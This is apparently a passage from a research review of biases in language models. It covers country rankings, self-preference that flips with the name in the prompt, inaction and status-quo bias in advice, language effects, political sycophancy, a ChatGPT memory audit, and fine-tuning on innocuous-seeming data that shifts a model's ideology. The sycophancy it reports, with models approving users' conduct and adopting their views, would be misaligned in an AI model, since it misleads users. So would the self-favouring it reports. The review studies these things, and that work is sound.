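*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) objects that the comparison gave GPT-4o no option for valuing the lives equally. The researchers repeated it for the same 11 countries, presenting each pair three times in each order. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle every time. When they removed that option, leaving a four-point scale, its answers again produced a ranking of countries. They conclude that the response format largely creates such preferences.

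That conclusion is too strong. A model with no leaning would have no reason to rank the countries when it had to choose. The neutral answer may also just be the approved one. GPT-4 gave such answers to Bai and colleagues' direct questions even though its word pairings were biased. Mazeika and colleagues expected this, and note that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. The objection does show that GPT-4o doesn't act on the ranking when it can decline to. Talk of an exchange rate suggests a readiness to sacrifice one group for another, and the experiment gives little support for that.

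The prompt's wording is also a problem, because the model has to choose which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, not whom it would rescue. Someone who thinks that all patients' lives matter equally might still be happier to hear that a hundred patients had recovered in a country with few hospitals than in one with many, because the first piece of news is more surprising.

### A preference that follows the model's name

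By the same method, GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested self-preference more directly by telling models who they were. The system prompt told the model, truly or falsely, that it was ChatGPT or Gemini, and instructed it to be "neutral and unbiased". The researchers made 240 requests under each condition and scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 means no preference.

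| Model | What the score measures | With its real name | With the other's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Preference for GPT over Gemini | 0.855 | 0.023 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Preference for Gemini over GPT | 0.978 | 0.525 |

ChatGPT preferred GPT under its own name but showed a near-total preference for Gemini when the prompt called it Gemini. Gemini lost its preference for itself when it was called ChatGPT. People also favour themselves and their own groups, so the models may have learned from text that speakers usually take their own side. But people don't change which group they favour when someone calls them by a different name, and no survey of human attitudes towards the two products could predict these scores.

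### Doing nothing and saying no

Some biases run in the same direction in models and people but are stronger in models. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment that compared how models and people answered moral dilemmas drawn from past research and history, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to report unethical practices at work. The models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, even when acting might help more people. This was true whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so the models weren't simply stricter about rules.

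The models also tended to answer "no". PsyPost explains that a model could recommend opposite things when a dilemma was reworded so that "no" to one version meant the same as "yes" to the other. A survey that used only one wording would record these answers as moral views.

Chatbots show a similar bias when they give advice about policy. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports how Wynes, Shah and Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested whether chatbots prefer whatever is already in place. In one prompt, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against requiring the pause, but when the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

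The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They ran each with trade-offs of every whole percentage from 1 to 100, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. The chatbots supported the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. On average, the odds of support were 7.5 times higher for an existing plan. (The two percentages alone give a ratio of about 4.5, so the higher figure presumably comes from comparing like scenarios with like.)

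Only 6.2% of the variation came from differences between chatbots, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. Chatbots showed no strong sign of this pattern when asked for recipes or home heating advice. They were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call that result tentative.

In the turbine example, the chatbot could have given the same advice by saying no twice, first to introducing the pause and then to repealing it. A bias towards "no" would therefore look the same as a preference for existing policy. The researchers used two phrasings of each scenario, which may have reduced the problem. Having the staffer ask "Should we keep the pause?" would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that prefers existing policy should say yes.

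Psychologists have long known that people also demand more evidence for making a change than for carrying on. The Waterloo figures cover only chatbots, so they don't provide a comparison with people. Some preference for existing policy is reasonable, because repealing a rule has downsides and there may have been good reasons for adopting it. That could justify a modest gap in a real case, but it doesn't obviously justify doubling the rate of support.

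### What people want generated pictures to show

A bias that contradicts what people believe could still match what they want from an AI. Someone who thinks most chief executives are men might like a model to show more women. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, tested this with a sample of 719 Americans representative by age, sex and ethnicity.

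Participants first guessed how many out of ten chief executives, firefighters, nurses, kindergarten teachers, thieves and terrorists are men or women. Nine unrelated questions hid the purpose of the study. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated pictures of ten people from one of these groups, ranging from no women to ten women, and judged which proportion was appropriate.

On average, people wanted pictures to show roughly the gender split they believed to be real. They guessed that 80% of chief executives and 24% of nurses were men. For both jobs, they preferred pictures somewhat closer to an even split, by about 14 percentage points for chief executives, but still with a clear majority of the usual gender. The results were similar for men and women, and for people with more and less sexist attitudes.

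Individuals varied more than the averages suggest:

| Picture that participants chose | Share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Exactly the proportion they had guessed | 26% |
| Only the gender they thought more common | 14% |
| Mostly the gender they thought less common | 12% |
| Half men and half women, though they thought the real split was uneven | 5% |

Most of the rest chose a majority of the usual gender that was slightly larger or smaller than their guess. Two-thirds of these choices differed from the guess by only one person, so some of them may have been attempts to repeat a guess that had been forgotten.

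The study measured people's wishes and didn't test any model. Still, its results make it less likely that the American public wants the surplus of women in models' stories about workers, at least if people's wishes for stories resemble their wishes for pictures. Participants thought that about 20% of chief executives were women, and they wanted pictures to show a higher share. Richter and colleagues put the share at about 10% in America's 500 largest companies, so a picture that matched that statistic would show fewer women than participants believed there were or wanted to see.

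### Do these biases mirror developers' norms?

Developers' wishes might explain biases that the public's stereotypes and wishes do not. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suggest that post-training meant to correct biases caused this. An and colleagues also suspect that developers overcompensated for some biases. This explanation is plausible, because the share of women in OLMo 3's stories rose at every stage of post-training, but neither audit tested it.

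Even if post-training causes the bias, developers may not have wanted it. A company might deliberately train its model to prefer women, or it might want equal treatment but train so hard against one bias that it creates the reverse. In the second case, the company is responsible for the bias, but the bias doesn't match its expectations. Karvonen and Marks's results look more like the second case, since the models favoured Black applicants and women despite explicit instructions to ignore race and gender.

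The pattern across jobs also fits poorly with a norm of helping underrepresented groups. Such a norm should help women most in jobs that employ few of them, such as carpentry, but Rozado found that their advantage was smallest in those jobs. A general preference for women, combined with stereotypes the model had already learned from text, would produce this pattern. The developers' norms could then explain the preference, but not why it is stronger in some jobs than others.

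A norm of helping disadvantaged groups also explains only some of the results on race. It fits the preference for Black applicants in Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts, and perhaps the preference for Muslims in the moral dilemmas. It can't explain why other tests found lower scores for Black men, more mortgage refusals for Black applicants, and a bias against Hispanic people in DeepSeek. Someone could attribute the favourable results to developers' values and the unfavourable ones to the training text, but they would need a way to predict which influence will be stronger.

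Company norms explain GPT-4o's neutral answer about the value of lives better than they explain its ranking of them. A company would want its model to say that all lives count equally, and GPT-4o did so whenever the format allowed it. The ranking appeared only when the format ruled that answer out. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models from different companies had more similar preferences, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the reason. Companies that share a norm could also produce this similarity, so the finding doesn't establish the cause.

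Developers do teach models to be cautious, which may account for some of the advice to do nothing. A company might reasonably prefer a chatbot that hesitates to recommend drastic action. But caution is no reason to change the recommendation when a question is reworded without changing its meaning.

The reply fails completely for the preference for whichever candidate comes first. Like the machine bias that Boelaert and colleagues found in survey answers, this preference doesn't reflect anyone's values. The reply also fails for self-preference. OpenAI might want ChatGPT to speak well of OpenAI's products, but it has no reason to want ChatGPT to prefer Google's products when a prompt calls it Gemini.

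## How the language and the user change which expectations appear

The prompt selects among the many patterns that a model has learned, so the model's bias can change with the prompt. A question in Thai resembles text that Thai speakers write, and a question from someone who mentions his church and his hunting licence resembles text from one part of American society. Mistral's model disfavoured France in English and favoured it in French. Buyl and colleagues found that models' descriptions of politicians varied with the language of the request. When Wang had small models imitate Europeans, the country's name had most of the influence on their answers.

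Models might still mirror society by reflecting the views of many publics and answering in each language with the views of the people who speak it. Three studies provide evidence on whether they do.

### The same survey in English and Chinese

In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu gave 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V3. They used the survey's own wording in English, simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China) and traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan), and asked each question 300 times.

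The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the answers in two languages. It is calculated by averaging the two distributions of answers, measuring how far each is from that average, and taking the mean of the two results. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If a model said yes 80% of the time in English and 40% of the time in Chinese, the divergence would be about 0.12.

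For most questions, the gap between languages was close to 0 in all four models. A minority of questions produced much larger gaps between English and Chinese, while answers in the two Chinese scripts were nearly the same throughout. When Han and Liu mapped every combination of model and language by similarity, the combinations clustered by language. An American and a Chinese model answering in English tended to resemble each other more than either resembled itself answering in Chinese.

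Answers in simplified and traditional Chinese are nearly identical, which fits poorly with the idea that a model mirrors a different local public in each language. Taiwan and mainland China have very different political systems, and a model that matched local publics should answer differently in the two scripts wherever those publics disagree. The test isn't quite fair, though, because the survey left out some sensitive questions in mainland China, and the two populations may differ most on those.

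Han and Liu also placed the models and about 6,800 survey respondents on the same liberal-to-conservative scale. In all three languages, the respondents' average position was clearly different from the models'. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the researchers added a second dimension specifically to capture differences between people and AI, but the gap also appeared on the first dimension. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its figures may change.

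The language also affected how much political texts shifted the models' answers. Before some questions, the researchers inserted a short factual text with a conservative or liberal slant. One described polls in which large majorities of western Europeans thought immigration had been too high, and another described how immigrants raise national income. Conservative texts shifted the answers most in English, and liberal texts shifted them most in simplified Chinese. Models could be equally open to persuasion in both languages and still show this pattern if their English answers start out closer to the liberal end, where a liberal text has less room to move them.

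### Where neutral lies in 16 languages

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from nine developers by having them write freely instead of choosing answers to survey questions. The models wrote in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration, democracy and public transport. For each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten on neutral instructions, for a total of about 74,000 passages.

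The researchers then turned each whole passage into an embedding and trained a simple classifier to distinguish passages for the position from passages against it. The classifier scored the neutral passages from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case for), and the average of these scores is the *neutral point*. It shows whether a model's supposedly neutral writing is more like the model's own case for the position or its case against. Because every combination has its own classifier, the researchers didn't have to decide what counts as neutral in a given language, such as Swahili.

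The neutral point changed with the language on every topic. On immigration, it was 0.43 above the cross-language average in German and 0.45 below it in English on the study's standardised scale, so the German passages leaned further towards the case for migration. The gap was widest on democracy, where the neutral point was +0.71 in Arabic and −0.96 in Japanese. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the variation in scores.

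| Source of variation | Share of all variation | Share of the systematic part |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic | 3.1% | 26% |
| Anything involving the model | 1.4% | 12% |
| Differences between passages within a combination | 88.0% | – |

The paper's main finding is that language matters about five times as much as the choice of model, but this comparison covers only the systematic variation, which is 12% of the total. Most of the rest comes from the wording of the request, because the ten prompts in each combination differed in genre, subtopic and phrasing. Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words hardly reduced this remaining variation. A single answer about immigration is therefore weak evidence of a model's stance, since it mostly reflects how the request was worded.

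Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic. No language was consistently further towards one side, so there is no uniform "Arabic bias" that a developer could subtract. The models shared this pattern. The average of ten models' scores predicted the eleventh's across languages and topics with a correlation of 0.61, which Amayuelas and colleagues estimate would be about 0.9 without sampling noise.

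A shared pattern could come from training text the companies have in common or from the wording of the prompts. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated the prompts, and all 11 models received the same translations. Replacing one word in a prompt with a near-synonym (such as "supporting" with "in favor of") moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. A second, independent translation would show how much of the pattern comes from the languages themselves.

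The researchers tested whether the neutral point in each language follows its speakers' values by comparing it with World Values Survey answers from 66 countries, weighting each country by its number of native speakers. They found suitable survey questions for 11 topics, and none of the correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. With only 16 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant even before that correction, so the test could easily have missed a moderate link. Grouping the languages by civilisation didn't explain which profiles were alike either. The most similar pairs included Spanish with Russian and Hindi with Swahili.

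The models' tendency to favour the case for a position over the case against it varied much less with language. A judging model compared the passages for and against each position and rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven. Those pairs favoured the case for the position 11.5 times as often as the case against. The imbalance was largest on gender, immigration and climate change in all 11 models, and in every language the models put more caveats into the case against. Another judging model rated far fewer pairs uneven, but the judges agreed on which topics were most uneven and on the direction of the imbalance.

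### Countries that move closer together

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, looked at the distances between countries. They took 13 items from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart on how justifiable things such as divorce, bribery and political violence are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o mini answered each item ten times in every language the surveys used. For countries with several languages, the researchers weighted the answers by each language's share of questionnaires, so Switzerland's score is 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian.

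The distance between two countries is

distance = √(average over all items of (country 1's answer − country 2's answer)²)

Suppose people in one country rate divorce 8 and abortion 6, and people in another rate them 4 and 3. The differences are 4 and 3, so the distance is √((4² + 3²)/2), or about 3.5. If the model's answers in the two countries' languages differ by 1 on each item, the distance between them is 1, so the model's answers are closer together than the people's.

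This happened mainly between the WEIRD societies described earlier and the rest of the world. Within each group, distances stayed about the same or grew slightly. The model's answers also matched the surveys best in English-speaking and western European countries.

How the model's answers compared with public opinion depended heavily on the subject. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers fell in the range typical of Western countries, whatever the language. On tax cheating, fare dodging and bribery, it condemned all of these in almost every language, more strictly than people do, so its answers matched neither Western nor non-Western publics. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's do. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, while the model's answers in many languages were around the middle of the scale.

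Some of the convergence follows from the method. Kenyans answered 86% of their questionnaires in English, so Kenya's score consists mostly of the same English answers from the model as Britain's and New Zealand's. Mexico and Spain share nearly all of their answers for the same reason. The prompt contained no clue to the country except the language, so the model could hardly distinguish between such countries. This limits the comparison, but the same thing happens when a Kenyan asks a chatbot a moral question in English without saying where she lives.

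GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and Vicario and colleagues tested no other, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

### Agreement and conflict between the three studies

All three studies found that models' answers change with the language, but none found that this reliably makes the answers match the views of that language's speakers.

Two studies seem to conflict over whether models preserve differences between cultures. Han and Liu found that English and Chinese answers form separate clusters, whereas Vicario and colleagues found that models' answers for Western and other countries converge. Both findings can be true, because a model's answers can differ between languages and still differ less than people's answers do. Clusters show which answers are most alike, but they give little indication of whether the gaps between those answers are as wide as the gaps between populations.

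The conflict over the makers' influence is harder to settle. *Clash of Languages* attributes little of the variation to the model, but Bladon and Bent found that Alibaba's Qwen took China's side far more than its Western rivals did. The neutral point probably wouldn't reveal such a difference, because if a company's training slanted all three kinds of passage in the same direction, the neutral ones would still lie midway between the other two. The 14 topics also include no disputes between particular countries, where Qwen's preference appeared. So the finding that "language matters more than the model" holds for how models frame general topics, but it is no reason to think that makers have little influence on the subjects they care about.

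### Agreeing with the person who asks

The user can change a model's answers too. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) distinguish excessive approval of what users do from excessive adoption of their point of view in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. A chatbot shows the first kind when it tells a user he was right to shout at his sister. It shows the second when it explains a tax cut as a conservative would because the user is conservative.

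Post-training is a likely cause. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), models that learn from human preferences learn to agree with users' stated beliefs. If raters tend to like answers that agree with them, training on their ratings makes models more likely to agree with users, as well as more accurate and polite, whatever the raters' politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models and models trained to follow instructions are more sycophantic on political questions.

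A user can reveal a view by stating it or by mentioning a group they belong to. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 13 models comment on short news items about 450 policy dilemmas, such as stricter air-quality rules that had raised both investment in renewable energy and factories' costs. Some prompts added a first-person opinion, some said the user belonged to one of nine political groups defined by the Pew Research Center, and some did both. Three judging models rated each comment from −10 (extremely left) to +10 (extremely right).

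The size of a model's shift towards a user's stated opinion did not predict the size of its shift in response to a group label. When the user gave both, the shift was usually smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. Giving the model a political persona changed its starting answers but had little effect on how far the user could shift them.

A model can repeat a user's stated opinion without any information about society, but adjusting to a user described only as a "Faith and Flag Conservative" requires inferring what such people think. Its answer may therefore follow the group's reputation, as Wang suspected with country names. The shifts may also be larger than in an ordinary conversation, because the prompt described the task as writing an analysis for a user with this background, which could reasonably be read as a request to tailor it.

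Jain and colleagues used real conversations that 38 American students had with a chatbot over two weeks. The students then rated how well political explanations from two models reflected their own views. Access to the conversations brought the explanations closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. When a model succeeded, students rated its explanations about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale than when it failed.

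Approval of the user's behaviour was easier to trigger. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a summary of what a chatbot had learned about the student, it became 45% more likely to approve of the conduct described in requests for personal advice. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

### An audit of 160 ChatGPT accounts

Most political tests send questions through a developer interface, where the model has no information about the person asking. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton University researchers instead tested ChatGPT through people's own accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the US midterms, they recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

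A browser extension sent each question four times from each account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for. Participants told the researchers their party, but the researchers never gave this information to ChatGPT. Two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being shown which answers had used memory.

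ChatGPT never answers the same question in quite the same way twice, so a gap between an answer with memory and one without could be chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the usual gap between two answers in the same setting:

memory effect = average gap between answers in different settings − average gap between answers in the same setting

If answers in different settings differed by 0.6 points on average and answers in the same setting by 0.5 (invented figures), memory would account for 0.1 points. The audit found a similar effect of 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory also moved answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

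These shifts are small, comparable to one answer in ten moving by a single point, but individual answers could shift much more. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and, with memory, one rated −3 that recommended the Democratic candidate. Only two of the 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for made such a recommendation, both with memory on. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial differences in tone or sources. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes the audit's finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

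The results are preliminary, and the design probably understates how much ChatGPT adapts to its users. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location. Everyone also sent questions written by political scientists, and their own wording might have revealed far more. In Törnberg and Schimmel's test, the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, which is a much clearer signal than most people leave in their chat history.

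### Which public?

A claim that a model mirrors "the public" should specify the population, the language and the user. Language alone doesn't show which public a user belongs to, because a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, Mexico City or Miami. Most of the survey comparisons described earlier used English prompts with no information about the user, so they support claims about a model's default answers in English. Someone who writes in Japanese, or whose chatbot remembers a year of conversations, may get answers that are biased differently.

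Sycophancy can produce a perfect match with public opinion in a model that favours no side. Suppose 60% of a country supports a new tax, 40% opposes it, and a model agrees with whoever is asking. If a representative sample asked it about the tax, 60% of its answers would be in favour and 40% against. The representativeness score would be 1, although the model had only told each person what they already believed. The same model would appear strongly left-wing to a researcher who sounded left-wing, and neither result could be predicted from its answer to an anonymous question.

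## How to test whether a bias is the majority view of the training population

To test the strong claim that a model's bias is the majority view of some population, a researcher has to compare the model's answers with that view and with rival reference points, on questions where these disagree. Most of the studies described so far used only one or two reference points, so their results often fit several explanations.

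### Choosing the population and the questions

The researcher should name the population before seeing the model's answers, because with enough groups to choose from afterwards, one will always look close.

Each question then needs a figure for every candidate. One survey can measure both the majority view and the perceived majority if it asks people for their own answers and for their guesses about how others answered. Measuring the makers' views requires surveying a company's staff and raters and examining its written principles. The facts matter only for some questions, since no statistic can show whether the rich should pay more tax.

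The test should use questions on which the candidate views differ. On paying for climate policy, for example, the majority view differs from what people think the majority view is. The results show which view a model's answers match when the views conflict, but not how often the model agrees with the public in general.

### Varying the wording and comparing versions

Testing a model's view on an issue requires more than one wording of the question. To compare models with their training data, Ceron and colleagues took 239 statements from voting advice tools in seven European countries, such as one in favour of free childcare. They wrote each statement in six ways, including a negation and a version with the opposite meaning, which help identify a model that agrees with whatever it reads. They combined these with 12 sets of instructions and collected 30 answers to each of the 72 combinations,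 or 2,160 answers per statement.

The order of the options should vary too, and some prompts should let the model decline to take a side. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.5 to complete sentences about disputed moral questions with a one-word judgement. In 94 of 300 attempts, the model commented on the question without taking a position. The researchers then made it choose, which suited their experiment, but a study of bias should report how often a model avoids choosing.

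Incidental details about a person in the prompt can also change the result. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models take a 62-statement political test while playing people from a set of 200,000 short descriptions. Even when the researchers added no political label, the largest models' answers covered up to 49% of the test's map of political positions. A prompt meant to measure a model's default answers should therefore include no details about who is asking or answering.

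Testing the base model as well as the assistant, as Bladon and Bent did, can show at which stage of training a match appears. But a base model may look neutral because it can't do the task. When Ceron and colleagues tested Pythia, an older open base model, it gave many invalid answers and had no statistically significant stance on four of eight policy issues. Including a few questions with an obvious answer, such as whether murder should be legal, would help detect this problem. If a model splits evenly on those too, its even split on immigration isn't evidence that it is neutral.

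### A worked example

These invented figures show the percentage of answers that agree with a statement in a survey, a staff questionnaire and repeated tests of a model.

| Statement | Majority view | Perceived majority | Developers | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 44 | 90 | 47 | 88 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 | 57 | 24 |
| C | 80 | 62 | 85 | 66 | 84 |
| D | 55 | 50 | 75 | 52 | 70 |

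The simplest measure of distance is the average gap in percentage points. The base model differs from the majority view by 23, 17, 14 and 3 points, so its distance is (23 + 17 + 14 + 3)/4 = 14.25. The last row below is for an imaginary model that tosses a coin, so it agrees with each item 50% of the time.

| Model | Distance from majority view | Distance from perceived majority | Distance from developers |
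|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 14.25 | 3 | 30.5 |
| Post-trained | 13.25 | 30.5 | 3 |
| Coin toss | 16.25 | 7 | 32.5 |

Post-training replaced one influence on the model with another. The base model repeats what people wrongly believe about each other, while the post-trained model gives its developers' views. On every statement, one version is above the majority's figure and the other is below it. But the distance from the majority changes only from 14.25 to 13.25, so someone who had only the survey of people's own opinions would conclude that post-training did almost nothing.

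The base model may be nearest to the perceived majority without having learned people's guesses about each other. The coin toss is also nearest to the perceived majority, because those guesses are close to 50% in this example. The base model's distance of 3 is smaller than the coin's 7, but four statements are too few to conclude much from the difference. Adding statements on which the perceived majority is near 10% or 90% would help distinguish a model that has learned people's guesses from one that has learned nothing.

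The group whose answers are closest to the model's can still be a poor match. In Boelaert and colleagues' test, the closest social group changed from question to question. When that happens, none of the groups being compared explains the model's answers.

### Why correlated candidates defeat a regression

A model may follow several candidates at once, for example by mixing people's guesses about each other with the developers' views. A regression estimates how much weight each one has:

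model's answer = b₀ + b₁ × majority view + b₂ × perceived majority + b₃ × developers' view + b₄ × facts + error

The weight b₁ is how many points the model's answer rises when the majority view rises by one point and the other candidates stay the same. If the strong claim were exactly right, b₁ would be 1 and everything else would be 0. A model that exaggerated the majority view would have a b₁ above 1. The facts belong in the equation only for questions with a factual answer.

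The worked example has only four statements, which is too few for this. The full equation has five unknown numbers, so countless combinations would fit the statements perfectly. Even without the facts, there are four unknowns, so the equation would fit any answers the model gave.

Adding questions doesn't necessarily help, because the candidates tend to rise and fall together. Suppose developers are always exactly 10 points more favourable than the public. A model that copies the developers then gives the same answers as one that copies the public and adds 10, and no number of questions could tell them apart. In less extreme cases, the uncertainty in each weight grows with the correlation r between the two candidates:

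standard error with correlated candidates = standard error with uncorrelated ones ÷ √(1 − r²)

In the worked example, the majority view and the developers' views correlate at 0.88. That makes the standard errors about twice as large as they would be with no correlation, and it would take more than four times as many questions to get the same precision. At a correlation of 0.99, it would take about 50 times as many.

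A plain correlation is even more misleading. The post-trained model's answers correlate at 0.91 with the majority view but differ from it by 13 points on average. They follow the views of the model's developers, who mostly lean the same way as the public but more strongly.

Poor measurement makes this worse, because a regression gives too little weight to a badly measured candidate and may give that weight to a similar candidate that was measured well. Public opinion is easy to measure well. When Wang split the European Social Survey sample in half at random, the two halves' country averages had a median correlation of 0.98. Developers' opinions are harder to measure. A survey of 76 practitioners, the number in Loakman and Lin's study, would have a margin of error of about 11 points even if it were a random sample. A researcher running a regression on such data could easily conclude that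 a model follows the public when it follows its developers.

### Checking the result on new questions

A researcher who tries several candidates, dozens of wordings and more than one distance measure can nearly always find some match. To guard against this, the researcher can settle the method and the weights on one set of questions, then predict the model's answers to a second set on other subjects. The prediction should beat simple alternatives, such as assuming the model always splits evenly.

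A basic check, which needs no regression, is to count how many new questions place the model nearer to the perceived majority view than to the actual one. If the count is 15 of 20, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 4% of the time. This assumes the questions are independent, so 20 questions on a single topic, such as immigration, would provide much weaker evidence.

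### Why the training population is hard to survey

All of this assumes we know the majority view. Pollsters can measure it for the public, but nobody has a list of the people whose text trained a model. Much of that text is anonymous or copied, some of its authors are dead, and a growing share comes from other models.

Even with a complete list, a normal poll would give the wrong answer because it counts everyone equally, while prolific writers contribute more of the training text. Suppose 90 people write one page each, and 60 of them favour a policy. Another ten people write 81 pages each, and two of them favour it. A poll would show 62% support, but supporters wrote only 222 of the 900 pages, or about 25%. A model that opposed the policy would therefore match the majority of its training population, weighted by pages, while disagreeing with most of the public.

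A survey could estimate this effect by asking people how much they post in public and giving more weight to the answers of those who post more. It would still miss novelists, journalists and anyone who wrote twenty years ago. People also write things they don't believe, such as a villain's speech or a quotation from an opponent, and they tend to write more about what makes them angry. Text is therefore a poor guide to its writer's private beliefs, even when the writer is known.

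Companies could solve part of the problem, since they know what text they collected and whom they paid to rate answers, and they could survey those raters cheaply. But most leading companies keep both their data and their raters' identities secret. Outsiders can learn more by changing the training themselves.

### Adding partisan text

In an early experiment of this kind, described in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further pre-trained small language models, now long out of date, on partisan news and forum posts, then measured the models' positions on economic and social questions. The models picked up political leanings from the text, and these leanings affected how well models built on them detected hate speech and misinformation.

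Because the researchers chose the text, the experiment is better evidence of cause than any comparison of finished models. But each collection leaned one way, while real training text contains opposing views. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model trained on a mixture reflects the average document, the most common opinion or the most prolific writers. Researchers could test this by training small models on text from an invented population in which a minority writes more per person than the majority it disagrees with, then checking which group's views the models express.

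### How economics lessons change views on crime

Post-training is easier to change because it needs far less data. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers about economics. In one version the answers favoured free markets, and in another they favoured the left's approach. Claude Opus 4 wrote them in dry academic prose, under instructions not to mention parties or politicians, and they passed OpenAI's checks on training data.

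The researchers then asked about other subjects, such as criminal justice, medicine and the environment. A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 1. The shift is the average score after training minus the average before, and a negative shift means a move to the right.

| Training examples | Number of examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
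| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice focused on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |

The last three sets resemble material that a company might use. Recommending country songs also moved the model to the right, and recommending pop, indie and hip-hop moved it to the left.

When the researchers put five of the economics examples in a prompt instead of training on them, the untrained model gave similar answers about economics, but its answers on other subjects changed much less. They suggest that training leads the model to infer what kind of person would write such answers and then answer everything as that person would.

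If so, the model must already have learned which opinions go together, presumably from text by and about people who hold them. What it learned about conservatives and progressives may overstate how closely people's opinions are actually linked. Researchers could test this by comparing the shifts with how closely real people's views on economics and crime are related.

One result doesn't match the views of any population. The researchers asked the models whether to turn left or right at a fork, or stir clockwise or anticlockwise. The original model chose the option associated with "right" 47% of the time, compared with 54% for the model trained on right-leaning economics and 42% for the one trained on left-leaning economics. Free-market economists presumably don't prefer right turns, so part of the effect seems to come from "right" having both a political and a directional meaning.

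Other details complicate the idea of a coherent ideology. Training on balanced economics answers also moved the model to the right, so the gap between the left-trained and right-trained versions is a fairer measure than either one's distance from the original. The right-trained model also became more extreme in both directions on prompts designed to draw out extreme views. Its score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on far-right prompts and from 0.11 to 0.31 on far-left ones. Training seems to have made the model less cautious as well as changing its politics.

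The effect was also much weaker in some tests. Google's smaller Gemma 3 model shifted by only −0.04 and +0.09. On the Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues used, GPT-4.1's partisan score went from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved the leftward shift and reduced the rightward shift more.

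The experiment shows that a small, one-sided set of examples can change a model's answers on subjects the examples don't cover. A developer could cause such a bias without intending or noticing it. Whether this has happened in any commercial model is unknown, because companies train on many kinds of examples at once, and one-sided sets may cancel each other out or be diluted.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

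Nearly all current models learned from the web, directly or through other models' output. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ask how much of what researchers know about language models is specific to web text. They and others have built models that learn only from text published before a certain date. These models have to be trained from scratch because, as *Lüshi-1840* (2026) points out, a modern model with extra training on old books has no true cut-off. That paper describes a Classical Chinese model whose training text ends in 1840.

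| Model | Last year of text | Parameters | Size of training text, in words and word fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | From 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
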